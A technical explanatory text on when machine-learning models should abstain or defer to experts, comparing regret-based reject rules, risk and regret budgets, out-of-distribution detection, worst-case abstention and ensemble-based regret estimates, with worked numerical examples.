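Real experts do not know θ. In research on learning to defer, a model passes some cases to a person or another model, whose answer may also be wrong. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) treats deferral as a special case of abstention. Its abstention loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and k(x) for abstaining, where the cost k(x) may vary with the input x. Most of the paper keeps this cost constant, but the main guarantees also hold when it varies.

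The variable cost is what a fallible expert requires. Let f be the fee and F(x) the loss that the learner expects from the expert's answer at x. Abstaining costs k(x) = f + F(x), so the model should answer where T(x, D) ≤ f + F(x). Now split the expert's loss in the same way as the model's, into the expected Bayes risk and the expert's own expected regret G(x). The Bayes risk appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

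E(x, D) ≤ f + G(x).

The rule is still a regret rule, but its rejection cost is higher where the expert is also ignorant. With a perfect expert, G(x) is zero and δ is just the fee.

Group B shows roughly how much experience an expert needs for referral to be worthwhile. Under squared loss, the learner's expected regret in this group is 0.083. An expert who starts from the same uniform belief and has seen n labels from the group has an expected regret of 1/(6(n + 2)), averaged over the possible labels. With one label this is 0.056, so consulting the expert reduces expected regret by only 0.028, less than a fee of 0.05. At that fee, referral is better than answering once the expert has seen four labels. A rule with a constant δ doesn't account for the expert's experience, so it refers every unfamiliar case, including those that are just as unfamiliar to the expert. For example, a hospital that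 refers its model's rejections to general radiologists may send them cases of a recently emerged disease that they know no better than the model does.

The cancellation assumes that the expert sees only x. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a reviewer who can look up the recipient's past purchases, may predict better than any function of x. Their expected loss can then be lower than A(x, D), which makes G(x) negative. Suppose a reviewer with access to purchase records is wrong about the newsletter one time in ten, while the best predictor without those records is wrong four times in ten. Then G(x) is −0.3, and with a fee of 0.1 the filter should refer the newsletter even though its own regret is zero.

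G(x), the expert's loss, also has to be estimated. The model's posterior contains no information about the expert, so this requires past cases with both the expert's answer and the true label. Without such records, a constant δ is a crude but workable assumption. It is most accurate when the expert is about equally knowledgeable across inputs unlike the model's training data.

### Budgets instead of a price

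Many users cannot put a price on abstaining but can say how many cases their staff can review, or how much avoidable error they will tolerate. For the classical reject option, Franc and colleagues call the corresponding problems the bounded-abstention model, which minimises risk at a required coverage, and the bounded-improvement model, which maximises coverage within a risk budget. Paplhám and colleagues state the same two problems with regret in place of risk:

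- minimise the average regret on accepted inputs, with coverage at least κ;
- maximise coverage, with the average regret on accepted inputs at most γ.

A threshold on regret solves both problems, as it does the problem with a stated cost. If a model accepts some inputs with a regret of 0.10 and rejects equally many with a regret of 0.04, swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the average regret. Such a swap is possible unless every accepted input has a regret at or below that of every rejected one.

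But the threshold and the budget are different numbers. Suppose the mail consists of five equally common kinds of message, and the filter's regret on them under 0/1 loss is 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30.

With δ = 0.05, the filter answers on the first three kinds, for a coverage of 0.6 and an average regret of 0.02. With a regret budget of 0.04, it answers on the first four, since their average is exactly 0.04, and coverage rises to 0.8. The filter then accepts messages with a regret of 0.10, two and a half times the budget, because the easier messages bring the average down. A user who wants to limit the regret of every answer needs δ. A budget of 0.05 is more than the first four kinds use but not enough for all five. To use all of it, the filter answers on the first four kinds and a random 16% of the fifth, which raises coverage to 0.832.

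Under a budget, unlike under a fixed δ, the decision on each input also depends on the mix of inputs. If the kind with zero regret stopped arriving, the other four kinds would have an average regret of 0.115. A filter with a budget of 0.04 would then have to reject most or all of the messages with a regret of 0.10, although those messages had not changed. With δ = 0.05, its decisions on the remaining messages would stay the same.

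A coverage target is the easiest to meet in practice. The user can rank unlabelled inputs by expected regret and accept the target share with the lowest values. Checking a regret budget requires the true label probabilities, or at least good estimates of them. The learner can average its own E(x, D) over the accepted inputs, but the budget then holds only under the learner's beliefs.

### The objection about noisy inputs

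The regret rule accepts inputs where even the Bayes-optimal predictor is often wrong, as long as the model performs almost as well there. Franc and Paplham present this as an advantage, but someone who relies on the answers may disagree. Mao and colleagues name self-driving cars among the uses of abstention because a wrong prediction there can threaten lives, and the danger to a pedestrian is the same even if the best possible predictor would also have been wrong.

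A theoretical example in the same paper shows how the two views differ. A plane divides a ball of evenly spread points into two parts. On one side the label is a coin flip, and on the other the position determines it exactly. For any constant abstention cost below one half, the best model rejects every point on the coin-flip side. A regret rule applied to a model that has learned the distribution would answer everywhere, at any δ.

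Which of these is right depends on what happens after the model abstains. If the case goes to someone who can only flip the same coin, rejecting it adds a cost and prevents no errors. A constant cost below one half describes a fallback that does better than the coin, such as slowing a car down. Slowing down costs about the same whether or not the pedestrian steps into the road. So the objection is correct wherever such a safe action exists, and δ alone is the wrong cost to use there.

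One remedy is to treat the safe action as another possible prediction, with its own fixed loss, instead of as a form of abstention. The theorem behind the regret rule allows this because it holds for any loss. For example, the mail filter could have a "check later" folder with a loss of 0.2 whatever the recipient thinks of the message, while δ = 0.1 would still apply to the analyst.

For the four-link message, the folder is now the best prediction under both curves, so the filter uses it and its expected regret is zero. For the forty-link message, the folder is again the filter's best choice, with a loss of 0.2, but a predictor with access to the true curve would sort the message directly and lose only 0.02. The expected regret is therefore 0.18, and the filter refers the message to the analyst. The filter thus sends noisy messages to the folder and unfamiliar ones to the analyst. Without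 the folder, the expected regret of the forty-link message was 0.48. It is lower now because a safe, low-loss option reduces the value of knowing the true curve.

The remedy requires assigning a cost to the safe action. A hospital or regulator may instead have a limit on how often accepted predictions can be wrong, and a regret budget does not guarantee that this limit is met.

### One rule for a risk budget and a regret budget

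Paplhám and colleagues solve the problem with both limits in place: answer as often as possible while the average risk on accepted inputs stays within a budget α and the average regret within a budget γ. Let r⋆(x) be the Bayes risk and g(x) the realised regret of a fixed predictor, so that its conditional risk is r(x) = r⋆(x) + g(x). Their theorem shows that every optimal selector answers exactly where

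(1 − λ) r⋆(x) + λ g(x) ≤ τ,

for some weight λ between 1/2 and 1 and some threshold τ. At λ = 1/2 the left side is half the conditional risk, which gives ordinary selective prediction, the practice of rejecting the inputs with the highest risk. At λ = 1 only the regret counts.

The proof uses a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a penalty weight, or multiplier. Let c(x) be the probability that the model answers at x, as before.

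1. The budgets apply to averages over accepted inputs, which are ratios: E[c(x) r(x)] / E[c(x)] for the risk and the same with g(x) for the regret. Ratios are awkward to optimise, so take an optimal selector with coverage ρ⋆ and multiply through by it. The selector satisfies E[c(x) r(x)] ≤ αρ⋆ and E[c(x) g(x)] ≤ γρ⋆.

2. No other selector can meet these two limits with a coverage above ρ⋆. If one did, dividing by its larger coverage would put its risk and regret below α and γ, and the original selector would not have been optimal. The optimal selector therefore also solves the simpler problem of maximising E[c(x)] under fixed limits, in which everything is linear in c.

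3. Attach a multiplier ν ≥ 0 to the risk limit and μ ≥ 0 to the regret limit. Suitable multipliers exist because a model that never answers meets both limits with room to spare. The optimal selector then minimises

   −E[c(x)] + ν E[c(x) r(x)] + μ E[c(x) g(x)],

   apart from terms that do not depend on c.

4. Replacing r(x) by r⋆(x) + g(x) turns this into the average of c(x) ψ(x), where

   ψ(x) = ν r⋆(x) + (ν + μ) g(x) − 1.

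   Each input contributes separately, so the minimum has c(x) = 1 where ψ(x) is negative and c(x) = 0 where it is positive.

5. Dividing by 2ν + μ makes the two weights add up to one. The result is the rule above, with λ = (ν + μ)/(2ν + μ) and τ = 1/(2ν + μ).

If both multipliers are zero, neither budget binds and the model answers everywhere. λ is 1/2 when only the risk budget binds (μ = 0) and 1 when only the regret budget binds (ν = 0). It cannot fall below 1/2 because regret is part of the risk, so a unit of regret uses up at least as much of the budgets as a unit of Bayes risk. Therefore, no pair of budgets leads to rejecting inputs based on their noise alone.

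Solving the rule for g(x) shows that the model predicts when its regret g(x) is at most (τ − (1 − λ) r⋆(x)) / λ. Each unit of Bayes risk lowers this limit by one unit under selective prediction, by a third of a unit at λ = 0.75, and not at all under the regret rule. With λ = 0.75 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.133 on a noiseless input and zero where the Bayes risk is 0.4.

Minimising risk under a regret budget and a required coverage leads to the same family of rules, as does minimising regret under a risk budget and a required coverage. Conversely, Paplhám and colleagues also prove that any rule in the family with a coverage strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal for the budgets it happens to meet, so no other selector can improve on its coverage, risk or regret without worsening one of the other two.

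The theorem assumes that the predictor's average risk and regret are finite and that some selector meets the budgets. The second assumption is restrictive for risk. If the Bayes risk is at least 0.4 everywhere, no amount of training can meet a risk budget of 0.1 unless the predictor answers nothing. The theorem also uses the true r⋆(x) and g(x). A learner can use A(x, D) and E(x, D) instead, and the same derivation then gives the best rule under its beliefs. On current benchmarks, though, the estimates of real methods leave them some distance from the true optimum.

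The remaining assumption is that the combined score has a continuous distribution for every λ in the range, so that no threshold equals a value shared by many inputs. This fails under 0/1 loss, where regret is zero wherever the model picks a most probable class. A sizeable share of inputs may then be at the threshold, and an optimal selector may have to accept a random fraction of them, as in the example with five kinds of message.

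Ties can also be useful. If a classifier has zero regret on 90% of inputs and must answer on 60%, any choice from the 90% gives zero average regret. Choosing the inputs with the lowest Bayes risk reduces errors without adding regret. Under 0/1 loss, anyone who uses the regret rule and has any estimate of the noise should therefore use that estimate to break ties.

### Two images

Paplhám and colleagues illustrate both ends of the range with two images under log loss. In the first, the true probabilities are split evenly between cat and dog, and the classifier predicts the same split. The second is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55.

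| Image | Bayes risk | Regret | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, predicted correctly | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Certain cat, predicted at 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the model has to reject one of the two images, selective prediction rejects the even split and the regret rule rejects the cat. The choice switches to the cat at λ = 0.54, very close to the selective end. At that point, the combined penalty on regret, ν + μ, is 16% higher than the penalty ν on Bayes risk. Under 0/1 loss, neither image has any regret, because "cat" is the right class for the cat image and both classes are equally good for the even split.

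These are the true values, which cannot be worked out from the classifier's output alone. The classifier gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for one image and 0.55 and 0.45 for the other, so a plug-in rule has nearly identical inputs for the two. Only a regret estimate from another source, such as a posterior over models, could identify the second image as worth another look.

### Which applications suit which end

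The selective end, λ = 1/2, suits systems whose fallback costs about the same however noisy the case is. For example, a car can slow down, a factory can scrap a doubtful part, and a laboratory can run a test that settles the diagnosis. It also suits anyone who has promised a maximum error rate on the answers given, since unavoidable errors affect users in the same way as avoidable ones.

Expected regret suits problems where much of the loss is unavoidable and the fallback is someone better informed who still can't predict the outcome with certainty. In credit scoring, for example, nobody knows whether a particular borrower will repay, so a lender that referred every uncertain case would pay underwriters to review many outcomes they couldn't predict either. It gains more by referring the kinds of applicants its data hardly cover, provided the underwriters know them better. Medical prognosis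 and weather forecasting are similar because the useful answer is often a probability, and even a forecast of 50% is useful if it is well founded.

A hospital that screens scans may need something in between. Specialists can correct the model on rare conditions, which calls for a high weight on regret, but the hospital may also have to keep the overall error rate of the automated reports below a fixed level. If rejecting the scans that specialists can correct does not lower the error rate enough, the model must also reject some that specialists will find just as ambiguous. Those rejections do not make the diagnosis more accurate, but they leave the decision, and perhaps the choice of a further test, to a doctor.

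## How the rule behaves on inputs outside the training data

A reject option matters most on inputs unlike anything in the training set. The mail filter rejected the message with forty links only because its posterior included two curves that gave different predictions for it. Expected regret rises away from the data only where the learner's candidate distributions make different predictions. Whether they do depends on the model class and the prior, because there are no labels in those regions to distinguish between the candidates.

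### A straight line

Suppose a learner fits a straight line under squared loss, with a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior, which gives every slope and intercept the same weight. The ten training inputs are centred at zero and their squares sum to 10, as with five inputs at −1 and five at 1. Expected regret is the posterior variance of the line's height at x, which is the height at zero plus x times the slope. The height at zero is an average of ten outcomes, so its variance is 1/10. The slope's variance is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which is also 1/10. Because the inputs are centred, the two errors are independent, and

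E(x, D) = 0.1 + x²/10.

With δ = 1, the learner answers only when x² ≤ 9, which means the input is within 3 of the centre. Even this limit is three times as far from the centre as the furthest training input.

With n training inputs of the same spread, expected regret is (1 + x²)/n, and the accepted region reaches √(n − 1) from the centre. A hundred examples extend it to almost 10 and a thousand to about 32, although every example still lies at −1 or 1. If the truth is a straight line, this is correct, because more examples at those two points improve the estimate of the line everywhere. But if the true mean is 0.1x², it equals 0.1 at both −1 and 1, so the data look exactly like data from a flat line. With a hundred examples, the expected regret at x = 9 is 0.82 and the learner answers. The true mean there is 8.1, the fitted line is near 0.1, and the realised regret is about 64.

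### Low noise where there are no data

In the earlier straight-line regression from Franc and Paplham, the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², so Chow's rule with ε = 1 accepts only inputs between −12.74 and −3.26. About 0.06% of inputs fall below −3.26, so a training set of ten has roughly a 0.6% chance of containing at least one.

Accepting only inputs from a region without training data does no harm to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the true line. A plug-in rule that is given the noise formula accepts the same region, but its line there is an extrapolation. It abstains on nearly every input it will receive.

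The regret rule accepts none of the inputs that Chow's rule accepts. For ten inputs with a typical spread and a flat prior, expected regret is roughly 0.27 + 0.12x + 0.25x². With δ = 1, the learner answers when x is between about −2 and 1.5, a range that contains about 90% of inputs. At x = −8, where the noise is lowest, expected regret is about 15. The total-uncertainty rule with ε = 1 would abstain everywhere, because the noise alone exceeds 1 when x is above −3.26 and expected regret exceeds 1 when x is below it.

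### Where expected regret stops rising

A straight line spreads out without limit as it leaves the data, but other model classes do not. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Under a local kernel, such as

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²),

inputs much further apart than the length scale l are almost independent. The table applies four model classes to the same ten examples, five at −1 and five at 1, with a noise variance of 1. The Gaussian process has s² = 1 and l = 1, and the other classes have flat priors.

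| Model class | Expected regret at x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Straight line | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| Quadratic | infinite | 0.2 | infinite | infinite |
| Local Gaussian process | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the training outcomes give no information about the function, so the Gaussian process's posterior variance returns to the prior variance s². Expected regret never exceeds s², so when s² = 1 and the fee δ is above 1, the learner never abstains. This is sound if the prior is correct, because guessing the prior mean has an expected regret of 1, which is less than a fee of 1.2. But users often set the prior variance by convention, and that choice can prevent the learner from ever abstaining. If the function is actually 5 units away from the prior mean, the realised regret is 25.

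Expected regret always has such a ceiling in classification, because it cannot exceed the highest possible Bayes risk, which for K labels is 1 − 1/K under 0/1 loss and ln K under log loss. With two labels, the learner therefore never abstains if δ is 0.5 under 0/1 loss or 0.693 nats under log loss. The effective ceiling can be much lower. Group B from the two-group example has an expected regret of 0.083 under squared loss before the learner has seen any labels, so with δ = 0.1 the learner makes predictions for that group even then.

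The constant model is the most dangerous of the four because ten examples determine its single parameter well, and it is then equally confident everywhere. If the true mean at each input x is x, the fitted constant is near 0 and the realised regret at x = 10 is about 100, a thousand times the expected regret. The quadratic model rejects too much. Examples at −1 and 1 cannot separate its intercept from its curvature, so it rejects even x = 0, midway between them.

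All four learners have the same data, so the data alone do not determine which inputs are covered. To reject inputs far from the data, a user has to choose a class whose members can disagree on those inputs and set δ below the value at which their disagreement levels off.

### What the prior takes for granted

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) explains why a Gaussian process with a local kernel seems to detect unfamiliar inputs. Its posterior variance at an input x is the constant prior variance minus a weighted sum of kernel values between x and the training inputs. That sum resembles a kernel density estimate, so the variance is roughly a constant minus the input density. This resemblance comes from the kernel and is not guaranteed by Bayesian inference. For example, if a function class contains only two functions that differ everywhere,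 enough data will rule one out, and the uncertainty will vanish at every input, including those far from the training data.

Neural networks do not necessarily behave like the local Gaussian process. A very wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. For networks of rectified linear units, D'Angelo and Henning found that the prior variance changes with the input and that the kernel does not act as a measure of distance. They trained such a model to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart and found that its most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than its least uncertain picture of clothing. This comparison of two extreme cases shows that the order can be wrong, but not how often. The prior over the weights also affects uncertainty. In a small regression problem, two priors led to similar fits on the data but very different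 uncertainty away from them.

High confidence outside the training data can also be justified. When D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic function, a local kernel gave high uncertainty beyond the data, while a periodic kernel gave low uncertainty. The periodic kernel was also more accurate on withheld data, with a mean squared error of 0.014 compared with 0.029. Someone who knows that the pattern repeats does not need to ask an expert to confirm it. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that direction can matter as much as distance. An extreme version of a familiar class may be far from every training example and still almost certainly belong to that class, whereas an input equally far away in an unrelated direction should be treated as more uncertain.

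Ordinary validation cannot show which prior is right about inputs far from the training data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) fitted four methods, including a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, to the same one-dimensional data. Their predictions and uncertainty bands were similar within the training range but differed visibly outside it. Uncertainty may also rise too little to reflect the size of the errors. *Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) tested a network that predicts turbulent stresses in fluid flow on a geometry missing from its training data. The network's epistemic uncertainty rose where the new flow differed most from the training flows, but not by enough to account for the errors. A threshold δ tuned on familiar flows would therefore accept too many of these predictions.

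### When more of the same data do not help

For the straight line, more examples at −1 and 1 reduced expected regret at distant inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which collecting more examples like those in the training set never reduces it. The training set contains only the first of two kinds of input, and its labels are fair coin flips. All inputs of the second kind share one label, which a hidden coin flip decided in advance. The training labels are independent of the hidden flip, so expected regret on the second kind under log loss stays at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however many examples of the first kind the learner collects. Observing one label of the second kind reduces it to zero.

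With any δ below 0.693, the regret rule correctly rejects these inputs as long as the training data stay the same in kind. Collecting more ordinary examples does not help, because the learner needs examples of a different kind. If a small share η of the training inputs is of the second kind, expected regret eventually falls, but the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before it falls much. So epistemic uncertainty, usually described as the part that shrinks with more data, shrinks here only if the data include inputs of the second kind.

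Young's other examples show that expected regret also depends on what counts as the unknown θ. In one, a function comes from one of two Gaussian processes that differ only in length scale, and θ specifies only which process it came from. Far from the data, both processes make the same prediction, so knowing θ would not improve it and expected regret is zero, even though the function is unknown there. A model that uses this score to decide when to abstain would answer confidently at every distant input. θ must include the function itself to avoid this.

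### Comparison with out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that do not come from the training distribution. Let p_id be the density of ordinary inputs and p_ood the density of foreign ones. The optimal score is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x). Flagging a small region catches foreign inputs in proportion to p_ood and raises false alarms in proportion to p_id, so a detector that is allowed a limited number of false alarms should first flag the regions where the ratio is highest. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.

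As Paplhám and colleagues point out, this ratio includes neither the labels nor the loss. The ratio does not fall as the training set grows, whereas expected regret usually does. Switching from squared to 0/1 loss also leaves the ratio unchanged, but can change expected regret completely. In the straight-line example, a detector would flag an input at x = 2.5 because no training input lies near it, but the regret rule with δ = 1 would allow a prediction.

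Some foreign inputs are a problem for the regret rule, though. If someone feeds a picture of a shoe to a digit reader, no digit is correct, so there is no Bayes-optimal prediction and no regret to compute. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give such inputs their own costs. Let π be the share of foreign inputs, m the extra cost of answering one instead of rejecting it, and ε the cost of rejecting an ordinary input. At a given x, answering is the cheaper choice where

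r(x) + m · π/(1 − π) · p_ood(x)/p_id(x) ≤ ε.

The first term is the conditional risk on ordinary inputs, and the second is the risk from x coming from outside the training distribution. With π = 0.1, m = 1, ε = 0.2 and a conditional risk of 0.05, the model abstains once the density ratio exceeds 1.35. The same algebra works if expected regret replaces r(x) and δ replaces ε. A user who expects both unfamiliar digits and shoes can therefore add a density term to the regret rule if they can estimate the ratio.

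### Oscillation, sparse data and noise in one example

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which the true function, the noise and the input density are all known, so they could compute every score exactly. Near the left end of the range, the function oscillates quickly with little noise. Around x = 0.4, the training density drops to 2% of its normal level. Towards the right, the noise variance grows as 4x⁴. They fitted a Bayesian linear regression to 50 examples. Its model class contained the truth, so none of its regret came from misspecification. New inputs were spread evenly over the range.

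Each score was then used to select the 20% of new inputs on which it was highest. The inputs with the highest conditional risk lay in the noisy region, those with the highest regret lay where the fitted curve was wrong, and those with the highest density ratio lay where training data were sparse. Two further scores, from active learning, were used to select the inputs whose labels would help the model most.

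Paplhám and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. When the two sets are the same size, the index also determines what share of each set belongs to the other.

| Pair of scores | Jaccard index | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk and regret | 0.26 | 41% |
| Conditional risk and any other score | at most 0.01 | at most 2% |
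| Any other pair, including regret and density ratio | at most 0.35 | at most 52% |

Two random sets of this size would overlap by 20%. Risk and regret overlap more than that because regret is part of the risk. Risk and the density ratio overlap far less, because the noisy region also has the most training data. The density also declines towards the left end, where the function oscillates, which probably explains some of the overlap between regret and the density ratio.

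The example was designed to make the scores disagree, so its figures are a poor guide to how much they disagree on real data, where regret and out-of-distribution rankings of methods agree weakly on most datasets. Estimation error did not cause the disagreement in the example, because all the scores were exact. The example also used the realised regret, which a learner cannot compute. Using a posterior average of the regret instead would select a somewhat different set of inputs.

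### Abstention against the worst case

A user who does not trust any prior can prepare for the worst case instead. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assume that the true classifier f belongs to a known class F and that the labels contain no noise. Their learner receives n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, which may come from a different distribution. It fits a classifier h to the training labels and chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining on each test input xᵢ. With an abstention cost α, it minimises the largest value that

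(1/n) Σ [aᵢ α + (1 − aᵢ) ℓ(g(xᵢ), h(xᵢ))]

can take over all classifiers g in F that agree with every training label. The true classifier is one of them, so its loss cannot exceed this maximum.

To find the worst g, the algorithm uses an ordinary fitting routine in an unusual way:

1. It combines the training examples, heavily weighted, with the test inputs, to which it gives the opposite of h's labels.
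2. The weight of each test input is proportional to 1 − aᵢ, its chance of receiving an answer.
3. The routine returns a classifier that agrees with the training data and contradicts h as much as possible on the answered inputs.
4. The algorithm adjusts the abstention probabilities to reduce this loss and repeats the process.

Kalai and Kanade note that abstaining wherever two consistent classifiers disagree can reject every test input, even when the training and test distributions are the same. Suppose each alternative to h differs from it on only one of 1,000 test inputs, a different one each time. The worst possible loss from answering everything is then 0.001, so abstaining is pointless. But if one alternative differs from h on a hundred long messages, the worst possible loss is 0.1, while abstaining on those messages at α = 0.2 incurs a loss of only 0.02.

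For training distribution P and test distribution Q, the expected loss under 0/1 loss is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d lg(3n)/n.

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible F is, and lg is the logarithm to base 2. If a tenth of the test inputs come from a region missing from the training data and the rest follow the training distribution, the distance is 0.1. With α = 0.2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The learner achieves this bound without knowing which region was missing.

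Kalai and Kanade also treat linear regression with noisy labels and measure the squared distance from the prediction to the true mean. This is the realised regret under squared loss, so their method is in effect a worst-case version of the regret rule, with α corresponding to δ. The bound has the same first term, and the second shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The learner needs the test inputs in advance. For classification, it also needs noiseless labels and a routine that finds the best-fitting classifier in F, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes. The bound covers average loss, so individual answers may still be badly wrong. The choice of F also builds in assumptions, as a prior does. If F contains only constant classifiers, one training label determines the prediction for every input, just as ten examples did for the constant model above.

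PQ learning, a related line of work, requires low error on accepted test inputs and few rejections on new inputs from the training distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) study versions in which F need not contain the true function. The second paper's bound adds the errors of the best available classifier to those of the learner, and counts training errors several times. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions, where the learner may stop partway.

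A cruder rule uses only the density p(x) of the training inputs and the density q(x) of future inputs, without a prior or a model class. Suppose that the loss from answering averages at most m over training inputs but can vary in any way between kinds of input. Let c(x) be the probability of answering at x.

1. In the worst case, all the cost falls on one kind of input, where it can reach m/p(x). The average cost of answering new inputs is then m c(x) q(x)/p(x).
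2. To keep this below some limit dm for every x, c(x) must be at most d p(x)/q(x).
3. Abstaining costs δ each time, so the model should answer as often as the limit allows: c(x) = min(1, d p(x)/q(x)).
4. The user picks the d that minimises the total worst-case cost, dm plus δ times the share of new inputs rejected.

Suppose long messages make up 1% of the training mail but 20% of the new mail, with m = 0.005 and δ = 0.05. The best d is 0.81, and the filter classifies all ordinary messages and 4% of the long ones. Its worst-case loss is 0.014 per message, compared with 0.1 for classifying every message and 0.05 for classifying none.

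This rule uses the same density ratio as an out-of-distribution detector to decide which inputs to accept. It ignores the labels, which is reasonable when the user knows only the model's average loss on training inputs, but the filter then rejects most long messages even if they are easy to sort. Answering a random 4% of long messages makes sense only as protection against an adversary. The densities are also hard to estimate for images or text, and an irrelevant feature can ruin the ratio. If each message carries a date, every new message lies outside the training distribution, and the filter will reject almost all of them unless someone removes the date.

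## Estimating regret from posterior samples and ensembles

Expected regret is an average over the posterior. This average has an exact formula for the straight line and the Gaussian process, but a neural network has too many weights for it to be computed exactly. The usual workaround is to replace the posterior with a few models and estimate regret from how much their predictions differ. Franc and Paplham tested their rule on a cubic polynomial, whose posterior is also exact, and left real tasks to later work.

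### From several predictions to one estimate

The procedure is the same for every loss.

1. Draw M sets of parameters from the posterior, or train M models that stand in for such draws. These are the members of the ensemble.
2. Run the input x through each member, which gives M label distributions p₁, …, p_M.
3. Average them to get p̄, and make the prediction that is best for p̄.
4. Estimate the expected regret as

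   Ê(x) = b(p̄) − (1/M) Σ b(pₘ),

   where b(p) is again the lowest expected loss that any prediction can reach when the label follows p.

Step 4 uses the general formula for expected regret, with a sample in place of the posterior. Under squared loss, the estimate is the variance of the members' predicted means. Suppose three members put the probability that a message is junk at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5 and the squared deviations are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so the estimate is 0.32/3, or about 0.107. If all three members give 0.5, the average is the same but the estimate is zero.

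| Members' probabilities | Squared loss | 0/1 loss | Log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.267 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.065 |

In the last row, every member gives "junk" the highest probability, so the estimate under 0/1 loss is zero even though their probabilities differ. With two classes, only members that favour the losing class contribute to this estimate, each adding (1 − 2q)/M, where q is its probability for the winning class. The members of an accurate classifier pick the same class on most inputs, so the estimate is exactly zero for most inputs. If a user has to answer 60% of inputs, the estimate can't help them choose among those tied at zero.

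Some of these zeros come from the small sample. If a tenth of the posterior favours the other class, five independent draws all miss it 59% of the time. More members would turn such zeros into small positive numbers. If a tie is genuine, an estimate of the noise can break it, as described earlier for the true regret.

### Where the models come from

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data. They differ in their random initial weights and usually in the order of their training examples, so training can end at different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Building the ensemble takes M full training runs.

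Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout sets a random share of the network's units to zero at each step so the network does not rely on any single unit. Users normally turn dropout off for prediction, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same input through the network many times. Each random pattern of zeroed units acts as a different ensemble member.

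The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, matching how sharply the posterior falls off there. Weights that the data barely constrain get a wide spread. The members are random draws from this Gaussian. For large networks, people often apply the method only to the last layer.

### Too few members, or members too close together

A small ensemble understates regret on average, for any loss. Because b is concave, b(p̄) computed from a few draws is on average lower than its value for the full posterior, while the other term of the estimate is unbiased.

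Under squared loss, the bias in the regret estimate can be calculated. Let V be the posterior variance of the mean at x. With M independent draws, the expected value of the estimate is V(1 − 1/M). The prediction averages the same M draws, so its expected regret is V(1 + 1/M). On average, the estimate is therefore half the expected regret for an ensemble of three and 82% of it for an ensemble of ten. Multiplying the estimate by (M + 1)/(M − 1) removes this bias, but individual estimates still vary widely. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the estimate from five members has a standard deviation of 71% of its mean. Near the threshold δ, the decision to abstain therefore depends largely on which five models training produced.

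More draws do not help if they all come from one region of parameter space. The forty-link message had two plausible curves, with junk probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and an expected regret of 0.48 under 0/1 loss. A Laplace approximation centred on one of the curves may produce a thousand draws with probabilities near 0.98. These all favour the same label, so the estimated regret is zero. Training several networks from random starting points is more likely to find both curves. If training reaches each curve half the time, the probability that five networks all reach the same one is 1/16. But training may not reach solutions in proportion to their posterior weights, so the spread of a deep ensemble has no guaranteed relation to expected regret.

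### Errors that all members share

Suppose every member predicts a probability of 0.6 for an input when the true probability is 0.1. The estimated regret is zero under all three losses, so the regret rule doesn't abstain for any choice of δ. The realised regret is (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25, under squared loss and 0.55 nats under log loss. Under 0/1 loss it is 0.8, because the predicted label is wrong nine times in ten and the other label would be wrong only once in ten.

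For squared loss, a short identity shows what the estimate leaves out. If π is the true probability, then

(1/M) Σ (pₘ − π)² = (p̄ − π)² + (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)².

The left side is the average regret of the individual members. On the right, the first term is the realised regret of the averaged prediction, and the second is the estimate. Neither term determines the other. For example, members at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give an estimate of 0.107 regardless of π, but the realised regret is zero if π is 0.5 and 0.16 if π is 0.1.

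Ensemble members share errors because they share data, an architecture and a training method. The extreme case is misspecification, where no model in the class is correct. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best model in the class and the members converge, so the estimated regret goes to zero even though that best model still has regret.

Alamri and colleagues ran an experiment in which part of this regret would be mistaken for noise if noise were defined as the uncertainty that more data cannot remove. They fitted a neural network and a logistic regression, whose boundary is straight, to a two-class problem with known probabilities and a curved boundary. With more data, the network approached the true probabilities, but the logistic regression stayed at a distance from them and remained more uncertain than they were. Networks with only one or two hidden units showed the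 same excess uncertainty, and making the networks wider removed it.

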